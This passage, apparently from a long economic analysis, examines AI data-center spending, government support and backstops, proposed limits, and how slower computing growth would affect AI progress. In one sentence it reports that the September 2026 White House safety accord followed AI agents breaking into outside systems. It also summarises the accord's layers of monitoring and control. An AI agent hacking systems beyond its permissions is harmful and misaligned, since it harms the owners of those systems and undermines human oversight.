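| 3 | $289 billion | $116 billion | $145 billion | $260 billion |
| 4 | $491 billion | $197 billion | none | $197 billion |

Spending falls by 24% in year 4, even though the equipment earns as much per dollar as it did in year 1 and no one has stopped using AI. That leaves it at less than half of the $442 billion it would have reached with another year of 70% growth. If the extra capacity also pushed earnings down to 20 cents per dollar, spending would fall to $98 billion, just enough to replace equipment that wears out. Hyperscalers could offset some of the fall with profits from their older businesses, but model developers have no such profits.

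Without the outside money, the industry in the example would have grown by 20% a year and spent $58 billion in year 3 instead of $260 billion. It would have had no reason to cut anything in year 4. Investors' belief in automation therefore let the industry buy several times as much computing, but it could not keep up that spending unless the belief came true in time.

Early investment can help bring this about by paying for the experiments that the research loop needs. Better AI could then raise earnings from 40 cents toward 90 before investors lose patience. NASA could not do the same, because spending more on Apollo could not make going to the Moon profitable.

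## What governments can do to support, replace or halt private AI spending

The US government would struggle to take over private AI spending, which was at least three-quarters as large as military spending in 2026. It has more influence over what that spending depends on, such as permits, power, loans and approval to sell models. In late 2026 the federal government was using that influence to speed up construction, although polls showed that most Americans opposed new data centers.

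### Private builders and public support

Private companies did most of the work on Apollo. According to the history *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA spent 80–90% of its budget in the 1960s on contracts for goods and services. Its own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while contractors' staff on the program grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Apollo was public in the sense that the government chose the goal and taxpayers bore the financial risk, whereas a data center's owner and lenders lose the money if it proves useless.

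Governments also help pay for the AI surge, and the largest US federal support is probably a tax rule. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment, including chips, in the first year instead of over about five years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 of chips saves $21 in tax at once, instead of $4.20 in the first year and the rest later.

If two-thirds of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026 goes on hardware, and 70% of that hardware is in the United States, the rule postpones up to $58 billion of tax on the year's purchases. The companies lose the matching deductions in later years, so the subsidy is worth about $11 billion if they discount future savings at 10% a year. The rule helps most while spending is growing. If spending fell, the companies would pay more tax than under the old schedule,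 because they would already have used up the deductions on their older equipment.

Other federal support is small compared with the companies' own spending. Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, reports a $3.26 billion federal loan for about 100 transmission projects. That is less than two days of the four companies' capex. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption, one of the largest, was worth about $928 million in fiscal 2023.

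The government is also a customer of AI companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four model developers were worth up to $200 million each, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Purchases on that scale could not replace private customers.

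Strict export rules reduce Nvidia's foreign sales but leave more chips for US buyers while chips are scarce. The US government also takes a share of the revenue from some of those sales, so it collects money from the surge as well as supporting it.

Some of the private capital comes from foreign governments. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, was one of four initial shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. Such funds can wait longer for a return than most investors, but how much they invest depends on oil revenue and diplomatic relations as well as on demand for AI.

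### China's state funding

China's government funds a larger share of its country's AI investment than the US government does, but the total is smaller. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in early 2025 it added a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. Bank of America estimated that AI capital spending in China would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in 2025, including about 400 billion yuan from the government. The five US hyperscalers spent $381 billion that year, roughly four times China's estimated total, though not all of it went to AI.

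Governments can keep funding AI when customers are scarce. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many of China's new AI data centers stood unused, after local governments had encouraged companies to build them. Private lenders would have been slow to fund more. State support makes Chinese spending less sensitive to a fall in share prices but more sensitive to a change of plan in Beijing. The difference is one of degree, since Chinese companies such as Alibaba also spend heavily from their own profits.

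### The dispute over a federal backstop

A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. It costs the government nothing at first and lowers the interest rate because lenders no longer bear the full risk. If a guarantee cut the rate on $100 billion of data center debt from 7% to 5%, the borrowers would save $2 billion a year. The government would pay only if the projects failed, but if they did, many would probably fail at once.

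On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). She soon withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure. On November 6, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that the country has at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He wanted the government instead to make permits and power easier to get.

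OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that his company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* points out that OpenAI had recently asked the government to extend incentives for US manufacturing to AI data centers and their equipment. A company can consistently ask for a tax credit while rejecting a guarantee, because taxpayers pay a known amount in advance for a credit but an unknown amount for a guarantee if things go badly.

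In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that companies might borrow so much that the government would have to rescue them to protect the economy. Eleven days before Warren's letter, Albergotti had argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025) that no technology company is "too big to fail" in the way that banks were in 2008, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

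Sacks and Albergotti are right about the failure of a single developer. If OpenAI collapsed because customers preferred Claude or Gemini, its rivals could take over its customers and probably its data centers. Their argument is much weaker for a general loss of confidence, in which every developer would struggle to raise money at once. The government would then mainly have to consider the damage to lenders and the wider economy, which was Warren's concern.

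Sacks's statement also doesn't bind anyone. NASA administrator James Webb tried to commit presidents and Congress to paying for Apollo until it was finished, with little success. A promise not to spend is just as easy to abandon, especially if it was made when there was no emergency.

### Public ownership and indirect guarantees

Since the dispute, President Trump has talked more about owning part of the AI companies than about guaranteeing their debts. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump raised partial government ownership in June 2026. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing the leading laboratories but said he "might" take stakes in them. He cited the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had gained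 about $60 billion. OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% of its shares in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake.

A 5% stake would be worth $70 billion at the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. OpenAI would receive that money only if the government bought new shares, not if the company gave the shares away. Either way, the government would lose money if OpenAI failed, so it would have a reason to help the company.

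Some public protection against AI losses may already exist. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, notes that private equity firms whose credit funds own AI-related assets often own life insurers too. If bad loans made an insurer insolvent, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders, usually up to a limit. Surviving insurers finance these funds, but many states let them recover part of the cost through lower taxes. This would protect people with annuities and life insurance, but it would not fund more data centers.

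For now, chipmakers are offering the guarantees the government has refused. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) describes a possible guarantee worth about nine months of Nvidia's revenue at its early-2026 rate. Nvidia could not raise taxes to honor it, as a government could.

### What a national project could buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what the government could achieve by taking the lead. They calculated what an Apollo-sized budget could buy, and what would happen if the government pooled the AI chips that US companies were likely to own anyway. For the pool, they projected Nvidia's sales forward, assumed that the US share of the world's AI computing stayed constant, and arrived at hardware spending of about $230 billion a year. The pool would contain the equivalent of 27 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in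 2023.

Those chips could perform a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 100 days, compared with 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> for the Apollo-sized budget. The headline estimate lies between the two, at 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025 and roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's.

The pool would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the 7.4 gigawatts would cost only about $8 billion. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

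The estimate assumes ample money and political support, and Berg and Ho did not predict that such a project would happen. They warned that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off the supply when the government most wanted the project. Large runs also need a series of smaller test runs, which extra money can't always speed up.

The project's budget is much smaller relative to private spending now than it was in 2025. The largest budget in the estimate was $244 billion a year, including $195 billion (80%) for hardware. The five hyperscalers' forecast capex for 2026 is $755 billion, which is three times NASA's peak as a share of GDP. If 70% of that is spent in the United States, and two-thirds of the US portion goes to hardware, they will spend about $350 billion on hardware there, or 1.8 times as much as the project would. The crude correction for spending unrelated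 to AI lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

The government could still contribute by pooling everyone's chips. Berg and Ho calculated that this would multiply the computation available to the largest project by four or five, and so bring progress forward by about a year. But many of those chips serve paying customers. If the government moved them to a single training run, cloud companies would lose revenue that helps pay for the next generation of chips, and the government would probably have to compensate them. In a long takeover, the public would therefore have to fund an industry that now partly funds itself.

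That expense would be enormous. The United States budgeted roughly $1 trillion for national defense in fiscal 2026. The hyperscalers' 2026 capex of $755 billion is about three-quarters of that, or four-fifths based on the companies' October guidance. The $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 would exceed the defense budget. NASA received 5.3% of federal spending in 1965, while $755 billion would be more than a tenth of federal spending today.

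Governments could fill a gap in private funding more easily than they could replace all of it. The fund manager Brill forecasts a $200 billion cash shortfall at the five hyperscalers in 2027. That is about 0.6% of GDP, between the peak shares spent on the Manhattan Project and NASA. Congress could afford that in an emergency, but it would be paying for a crash program on behalf of some of the world's most profitable companies. It would more likely offer guarantees, which cost less at first.

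### Permits, power and local opposition

Most obstacles to data centers are local. A county board can refuse to rezone land, and a utility may be unable to supply enough power. Polling cited in Trump's October interview found that 71% of Americans opposed building data centers. This was mainly a concern for Republicans before the November midterm elections, because Trump had strongly supported data centers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that residents objected to the demand for electricity, higher utility bills and other local effects.

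In their commentary *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, Raskin and Kristina Karlsson (2026) credit opposition to data centers with a critical role in the Democrats' good midterm results. Both are campaigning against the industry, and a general swing to one party is weak evidence about a single issue.

Before the new members took their seats, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, and Trump signed it on December 3. Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that the act shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Administration officials hope it will lead to $1.5 trillion of energy investment.

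The law also makes large computing sites pay the transmission costs that regulators assign to them, and federal energy regulators have 90 days to propose the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). These charges are unlikely to stop much construction. Power connections account for about $0.4 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, so doubling their cost would raise the total by only 5%.

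*How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) calls the law part of a plan to shield the industry from economic reality. The law does help the industry keep growing by removing delays. If the $5.6 billion of computing hardware on such a campus sat idle for a year while its owner waited for power, it would lose about $1.1 billion of its value. But "bailout" is misleading if it suggests a rescue of failing borrowers, since faster permits do nothing for a company that can't repay its loans.

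The law changes federal environmental review, but counties and cities generally decide zoning. *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Tom Fitzgerald, Fox 5, 2026) reports concern about further data center growth in Loudoun County, Virginia, which already has a very large concentration of them. When one county refuses a project, the developer usually takes it elsewhere. Local opposition would reduce total spending only if it spread to most places with enough electricity, or if Congress or several large states made it policy.

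### Proposals for a pause or binding limits

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. Proposals to do so would restrict different things and affect spending in different ways. In October 2025, a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers that December. In July 2026, lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models.

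| Limit | Direct effect | Likely effect on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new data centers | Stops construction | New orders for buildings and chips fall, but existing chips earn higher rents |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Stops the largest runs | Demand for research computing falls, while sales of existing models continue |
| Power to shut down models | Stops some sales | Revenue falls at once, but debts and rent remain |

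A cap on training would affect model developers more than its narrow wording might suggest. Anthropic spends far more on developing future models than on serving customers. If a law banned its largest training runs, the company might still be bound by its long-term computing contracts.

A shutdown would be the most damaging, because everything else depends on customers' payments. If investors thought a shutdown likely, they would demand higher returns as soon as the law granting the power passed, before the government used it.

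None of these proposals was US federal law in early December 2026. Even pre-release reviews of new models are voluntary. An executive order in June gave developers a formal way to submit their models, according to the accounting firm EY, and several had already agreed to give the government early access.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) is also voluntary. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

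- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The September text had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

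The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Its four layers of control do not limit how much a company may spend, how large a model it may train or how many data centers it may build. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which together account for $440 billion of the $755 billion in hyperscaler capex forecast for 2026, did not sign.

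The accord could still affect funding indirectly. An auditor's report that a model was unsafe might delay the model's release and the revenue from it. Safety worries have already affected one source of capital. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

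### From yearly votes to emergency decisions

Politicians can still end the AI surge, but they would have to act. Apollo needed a majority in Congress every year, so opponents could end it by refusing to approve more money. Data centers don't need that vote, so opponents would have to pass a law to stop them nationally, against the wishes of some very large companies and, in late 2026, of the president.

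AI companies have built political support, as NASA did, but by different means. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group aligned with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. NASA won allies in Congress with contracts that brought jobs to many states, but a finished data center employs few people for its size and may raise its neighbors' electricity bills.

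If private funding failed, political inaction would instead let construction stop. To keep it going, Congress would have to vote for guarantees or direct spending, perhaps within weeks, and its members would face voters who mostly oppose data centers. The most important political decision about the surge may therefore come after investors have begun to withdraw.

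## What happens to AI progress if spending slows

If investors withdrew and no government replaced them, AI companies would still own the chips they had bought, and each new dollar would still buy more computing than the year before. The world's total AI computing would therefore probably keep growing even if spending halved. AI models would keep improving too, but reaching a given level of ability might take two to three times as long. If companies stopped buying chips altogether, their existing ones would be nearly worthless within about five years. The methods, trained models and skilled people could stay useful for much longer.

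### From dollars to computing

Two rates determine how much computing companies buy from one year to the next:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Berg and Ho assumed that price-performance improves by 30% a year. In the latest measurement, Epoch AI used the chips sold in each quarter of 2023 to 2025 to estimate an improvement of 49% a year after adjusting for inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), or 45% without the adjustment. The hyperscalers' capex figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so 45% is the right rate to combine with them.

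| Spending next year | Computing bought, at 30% | Computing bought, at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% | 2.2 times this year's | 2.5 times |
| Stays flat | 1.3 times | 1.45 times |
| Halves | 0.65 times | 0.73 times |

The top right figure closely matches actual growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The match is partly luck, because capex also pays for buildings, and companies other than hyperscalers buy chips. Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but Epoch AI found the change was not statistically significant and might only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

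If the price of computing keeps falling by nearly a third each year, the same money will buy about 45% more computing each year. If spending halved and then stayed at that level, the amount of computing bought would fall to 73% of its peak in the first year and pass the old peak in the second (0.73 × 1.45 = 1.05). If spending fell as US telecom investment did after 2000, to 48% of its peak within three years, companies would still buy more computing in each of those years than in the peak year. If it fell as British railway investment did in the 1840s, they would buy about 9% less in the third year than in the peak year. Falling prices did not offset NASA's spending cuts in this way, because the price of a Saturn V did not drop at that rate.

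The effect of a slowdown would depend heavily on its timing, because chips' performance per dollar improves in spurts. It rose at only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If companies had spent half as much in 2025 as in 2024, they would still have bought almost as much computing power. In a year like 2023, the same cut would have reduced their purchases by nearly half.

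A slump could also change the 45% rate. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, so it could cut prices to keep its customers, and a dollar would buy more computing power. Over several years, a slump could have the opposite effect, because chip designers pay for new generations of chips with sales of earlier ones.

### How the installed stock cushions a fall

Companies use all the chips they own, including those bought in earlier years, so the next table shows the total stock under four spending paths. It assumes that purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year for a long time, that price-performance keeps rising by 45% a year, and that every chip works for exactly five years. The stock just before the change is set to 1.

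| Spending path | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 39 | 98 |
| Stays flat | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Stops completely | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0 |

When spending halves, the stock of computing still grows by 42% in the first year and doubles in two. The few chips that retire are old and weak, so even the smaller purchases more than replace them. When purchases stop completely, companies keep 85% of their computing for three years and then lose nearly all of it in the next two, because after years of rapid growth most chips are about the same age. Chips bought in the last year alone make up 61% of the stock. If chips lasted only three years, a complete stop would leave 64% of the stock after two years and nothing after three.

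The stock of AI chips is new. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total worldwide AI chip sales at the equivalent of just over 15 million H100s. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips added another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Chips rarely break within five years. Sean Goedecke points to Summit, a US government supercomputer that ran more than 27,000 Nvidia chips from 2018 to 2024, apparently without needing a second set. But developers stop using chips for frontier work sooner. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs from 2017 onward and found that developers last used each one to train a leading model between 2.3 and 4.5 years after its release, with a median of 3.9 years.

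Owners may also switch off chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that new chips do more work per watt. An owner who is short of power can therefore earn more by using it for new chips instead of old ones. If capital ran short while customers kept paying, fewer new chips would arrive to compete for power, and the old ones would stay in use longer. If customers left too, owners would retire old chips sooner, leaving less computing capacity to soften the slowdown.

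Construction times also delay the effect of a spending cut. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so computing capacity in the first two years of a slump depends largely on earlier decisions, if companies finish the sites they have started. A shortage of new sites would appear later, possibly after investors had returned.

Growth in the largest training runs would slow much more than growth in the total stock. These runs have been growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as chip sales, partly because developers trained for longer and used more chips on one model. If spending went flat and the largest run used a constant share of the stock, runs would eventually grow by only 45% a year. A tenfold increase would then take about six years instead of 17 months.

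### What slower computing does to capability forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct forecast. It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

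Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Y is the time horizon, C the computing used for training, and A the quality of the algorithms. The first equation treats better algorithms as equivalent to more computing. The second is the equation for the research loop, except that research effort now consists only of E, the computing used for experiments. If E grows steadily, the second equation settles into a state where algorithms improve at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. Algorithms and training then both depend on computing, and if the two uses keep constant shares of a developer's research budget, the result is:

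growth of Y = k × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research computing

k measures how much the horizon lengthens when only training computing increases. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so a model trained with ten times the computing and the same algorithms would have a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The formula implies that if computing grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

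They tested one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computing. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and tests, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had trained the larger versions. The fit covers a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing, but it uses only 30 data points, and the line flattens slightly at the top.

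The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget to 2030, in which the budget grows more slowly from about 2028 but does not collapse.

| Milestone | If the old trend continues | With slower computing growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | | 7 years later than on trend |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | | 2 years later, or 7 if returns diminish |

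Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. In the last row, the delay grows from two years to seven if the slight flattening in the test data is real, because each further gain would then need more computing than the one before.

The calendar years are probably out of date, because METR found that Anthropic's models had improved almost twice as fast since October 2025. The proportional rule is more useful and can be combined with the stock table. In OpenAI's data, the time horizon and research computing grew at nearly the same rate, so one doubles when the other does. If research takes a constant share of the stock, lengthening the horizon from a working day to a working month takes 3.3 years if spending grows 70% a year, about 6.8 years if it stays flat, and 8.7 years if it halves first.

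These delays could be too long, since the model excludes any contribution from researchers, human or AI. Including human staff makes little difference. If the number of staff keeps growing while computing growth halves, the horizon's growth falls by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter more. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on computing to slow progress only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

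METR did not attribute the acceleration at Anthropic to computing power used for training, which seems to be evidence against a strict link between computing power and progress. But the model's input also includes computing power used for experiments. If Tadepalli is right about how much extra chips for experiments matter, the acceleration fits the model fairly well, and a company that had to stop adding chips would lose much of that acceleration.

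### Whether algorithms would keep improving

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if AI investments fail to bring in enough revenue and companies cut back sharply, developers would have less new computing power and depend more on better algorithms. There is disagreement over how fast algorithms can improve if budgets for experiments stop growing.

Most estimates of recent progress are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply a three- to fourfold yearly gain in training efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold gain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. All of these estimates cover a period when computing was also growing quickly, so they can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

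If experiment computing stops growing, the model's second equation implies that algorithms will improve by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. This assumes that algorithms have been improving 3.5-fold a year and that β is 1, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's average.

| Years after experiment computing stops growing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency with constant experiment computing | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
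| Efficiency if the old rate had continued | 3.5 | 12 | 43 |

Progress slows quickly but doesn't stop, with efficiency still rising by 36% in the third year. This case is harsher than flat spending, under which the stock of chips would keep growing.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a more pessimistic answer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the inventions responsible. They removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, the components accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other inventions in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain.

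Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as computing increases. So part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from a few old ones that help more as budgets grow, and that part of the progress would end when budgets stopped growing.

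Small budgets can also lead researchers to overlook good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, which need it less.

The 88% figure from Gundlach and colleagues depends on a very long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size. Their work also covers only the first stage of training, not the later stages behind much of the recent progress in reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates yearly efficiency gains of about four- or fivefold from leading models, but it does not settle the matter either. It assumes that the gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

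However, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and now very modest goal. Because the goal was fixed, developers could benefit from the improvements without larger training runs, though researchers may still have needed growing budgets to find them.

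Algorithms would probably keep improving for years after spending leveled off, but more slowly than three- or fourfold a year. Automated research could reduce the slowdown but would be unlikely to prevent it, because it did not yet seem self-sustaining in 2026 and the AI systems doing the research also need chips.

### Wartime research after the money stopped

Progress can also continue long after a funder leaves, in places and companies the original program didn't plan for. The best evidence comes from OSRD, the wartime agency that funded radar research. At OSRD's height, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

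Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and linked the resulting inventions to US patents. They divided the country into clusters, each pairing one county with one area of technology, such as communications. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with large and small shares.

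Before the war, the clusters that would receive the most OSRD money and those that would receive none were growing at similar rates. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, so the gap was still widening 25 years after the war.

The growth was not continuous. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and its Radiation Laboratory, communications patents rose nearly 30-fold during the war, returned to almost their prewar level, and then rose sharply in the 1950s. By 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar figure. Someone judging the program in 1948 might reasonably have concluded that its effects had ended when its funding did.

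The Cold War brought new federal research money to many of the same places, which could explain the later growth. Gross and Sampat tested this by controlling for the share of each cluster's postwar patents that the government had funded, and the effect of OSRD was unchanged. They also found similar effects in clusters with much, little and no government-funded patenting after the war. So the growth benefited from later federal research money but did not depend on it. However, neither check covers ordinary military purchases, and a company that sold radar sets to the Air Force could have funded its own research from the profits.

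The later patents mostly did not cite OSRD inventions or come from the companies that had worked for OSRD. New companies started in the funded clusters, others moved in, and inventors increasingly built on their neighbors' work. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that a doubling of OSRD patents was associated with 60% to 65% higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

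However, the effect came entirely from the 5% of counties that had been the most inventive before the war, so money alone did not create new centers of invention. Patenting also declined in lightly funded clusters, which suggests that some of the growth came from research moving between places. Relocation within the country probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because by 1970 US patenting in the most heavily funded technologies had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting.

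### What would outlast the AI surge

The AI surge would leave behind knowledge and people, as OSRD did, along with a great deal of equipment.

| What the money paid for | How long it would last | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Indefinitely | Some work only at large scale |
| Model weights | Indefinitely | Running them takes chips and power |
| Trained people | A career | They may move to other fields |
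| Power connections | Decades | Worth little if nobody wants the computing |
| Buildings | Perhaps 20 years | Newer chips may need more power or cooling |
| Chips | About 4 years at the frontier, somewhat longer for other work | Newer chips do the same work more cheaply |
| Ability to train ever larger models | Ends when the computing available stops growing | Needs new money every year |

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, have no equivalent in the earlier programs. Copying them costs almost nothing, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones. Even if every developer stopped training, anyone with enough chips could still run a model close to the frontier, and running it would probably get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to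 tenfold a year for frontier models. Part of that decline comes from training new, smaller models, which costs far less than training larger ones.

Closed models could be lost more easily than open ones. If a developer went bankrupt, a buyer could lock its weights away, and much of its unpublished knowledge would leave with its staff. Those people could still start companies or teach, as the wartime physicists did. But AI now does part of the research at companies such as Anthropic, and the models that do it would survive as files, unused until someone paid for the computing to run them.

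Most of the money goes into computing hardware, which loses its value soonest. But a later owner could put new chips in the same buildings and use the same power connections, saving a lot of time as well as money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips takes about six months, while building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years.

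Existing chips could still help AI progress for a few years after spending slowed. If owners had more computing than customers wanted, rental prices would fall, and universities and small companies could run experiments they cannot afford now. Researchers would have to move quickly, because the chips would age. Middlesex County's take-off came several years after the war, and after a similar delay most of the chips from an AI slump would be obsolete.

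Returning to ever-larger training runs would take longest, because it requires chip factories as well as data centers. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, so if a slump led chipmakers to cancel new plants, computing power could stay scarce for years after investors returned.
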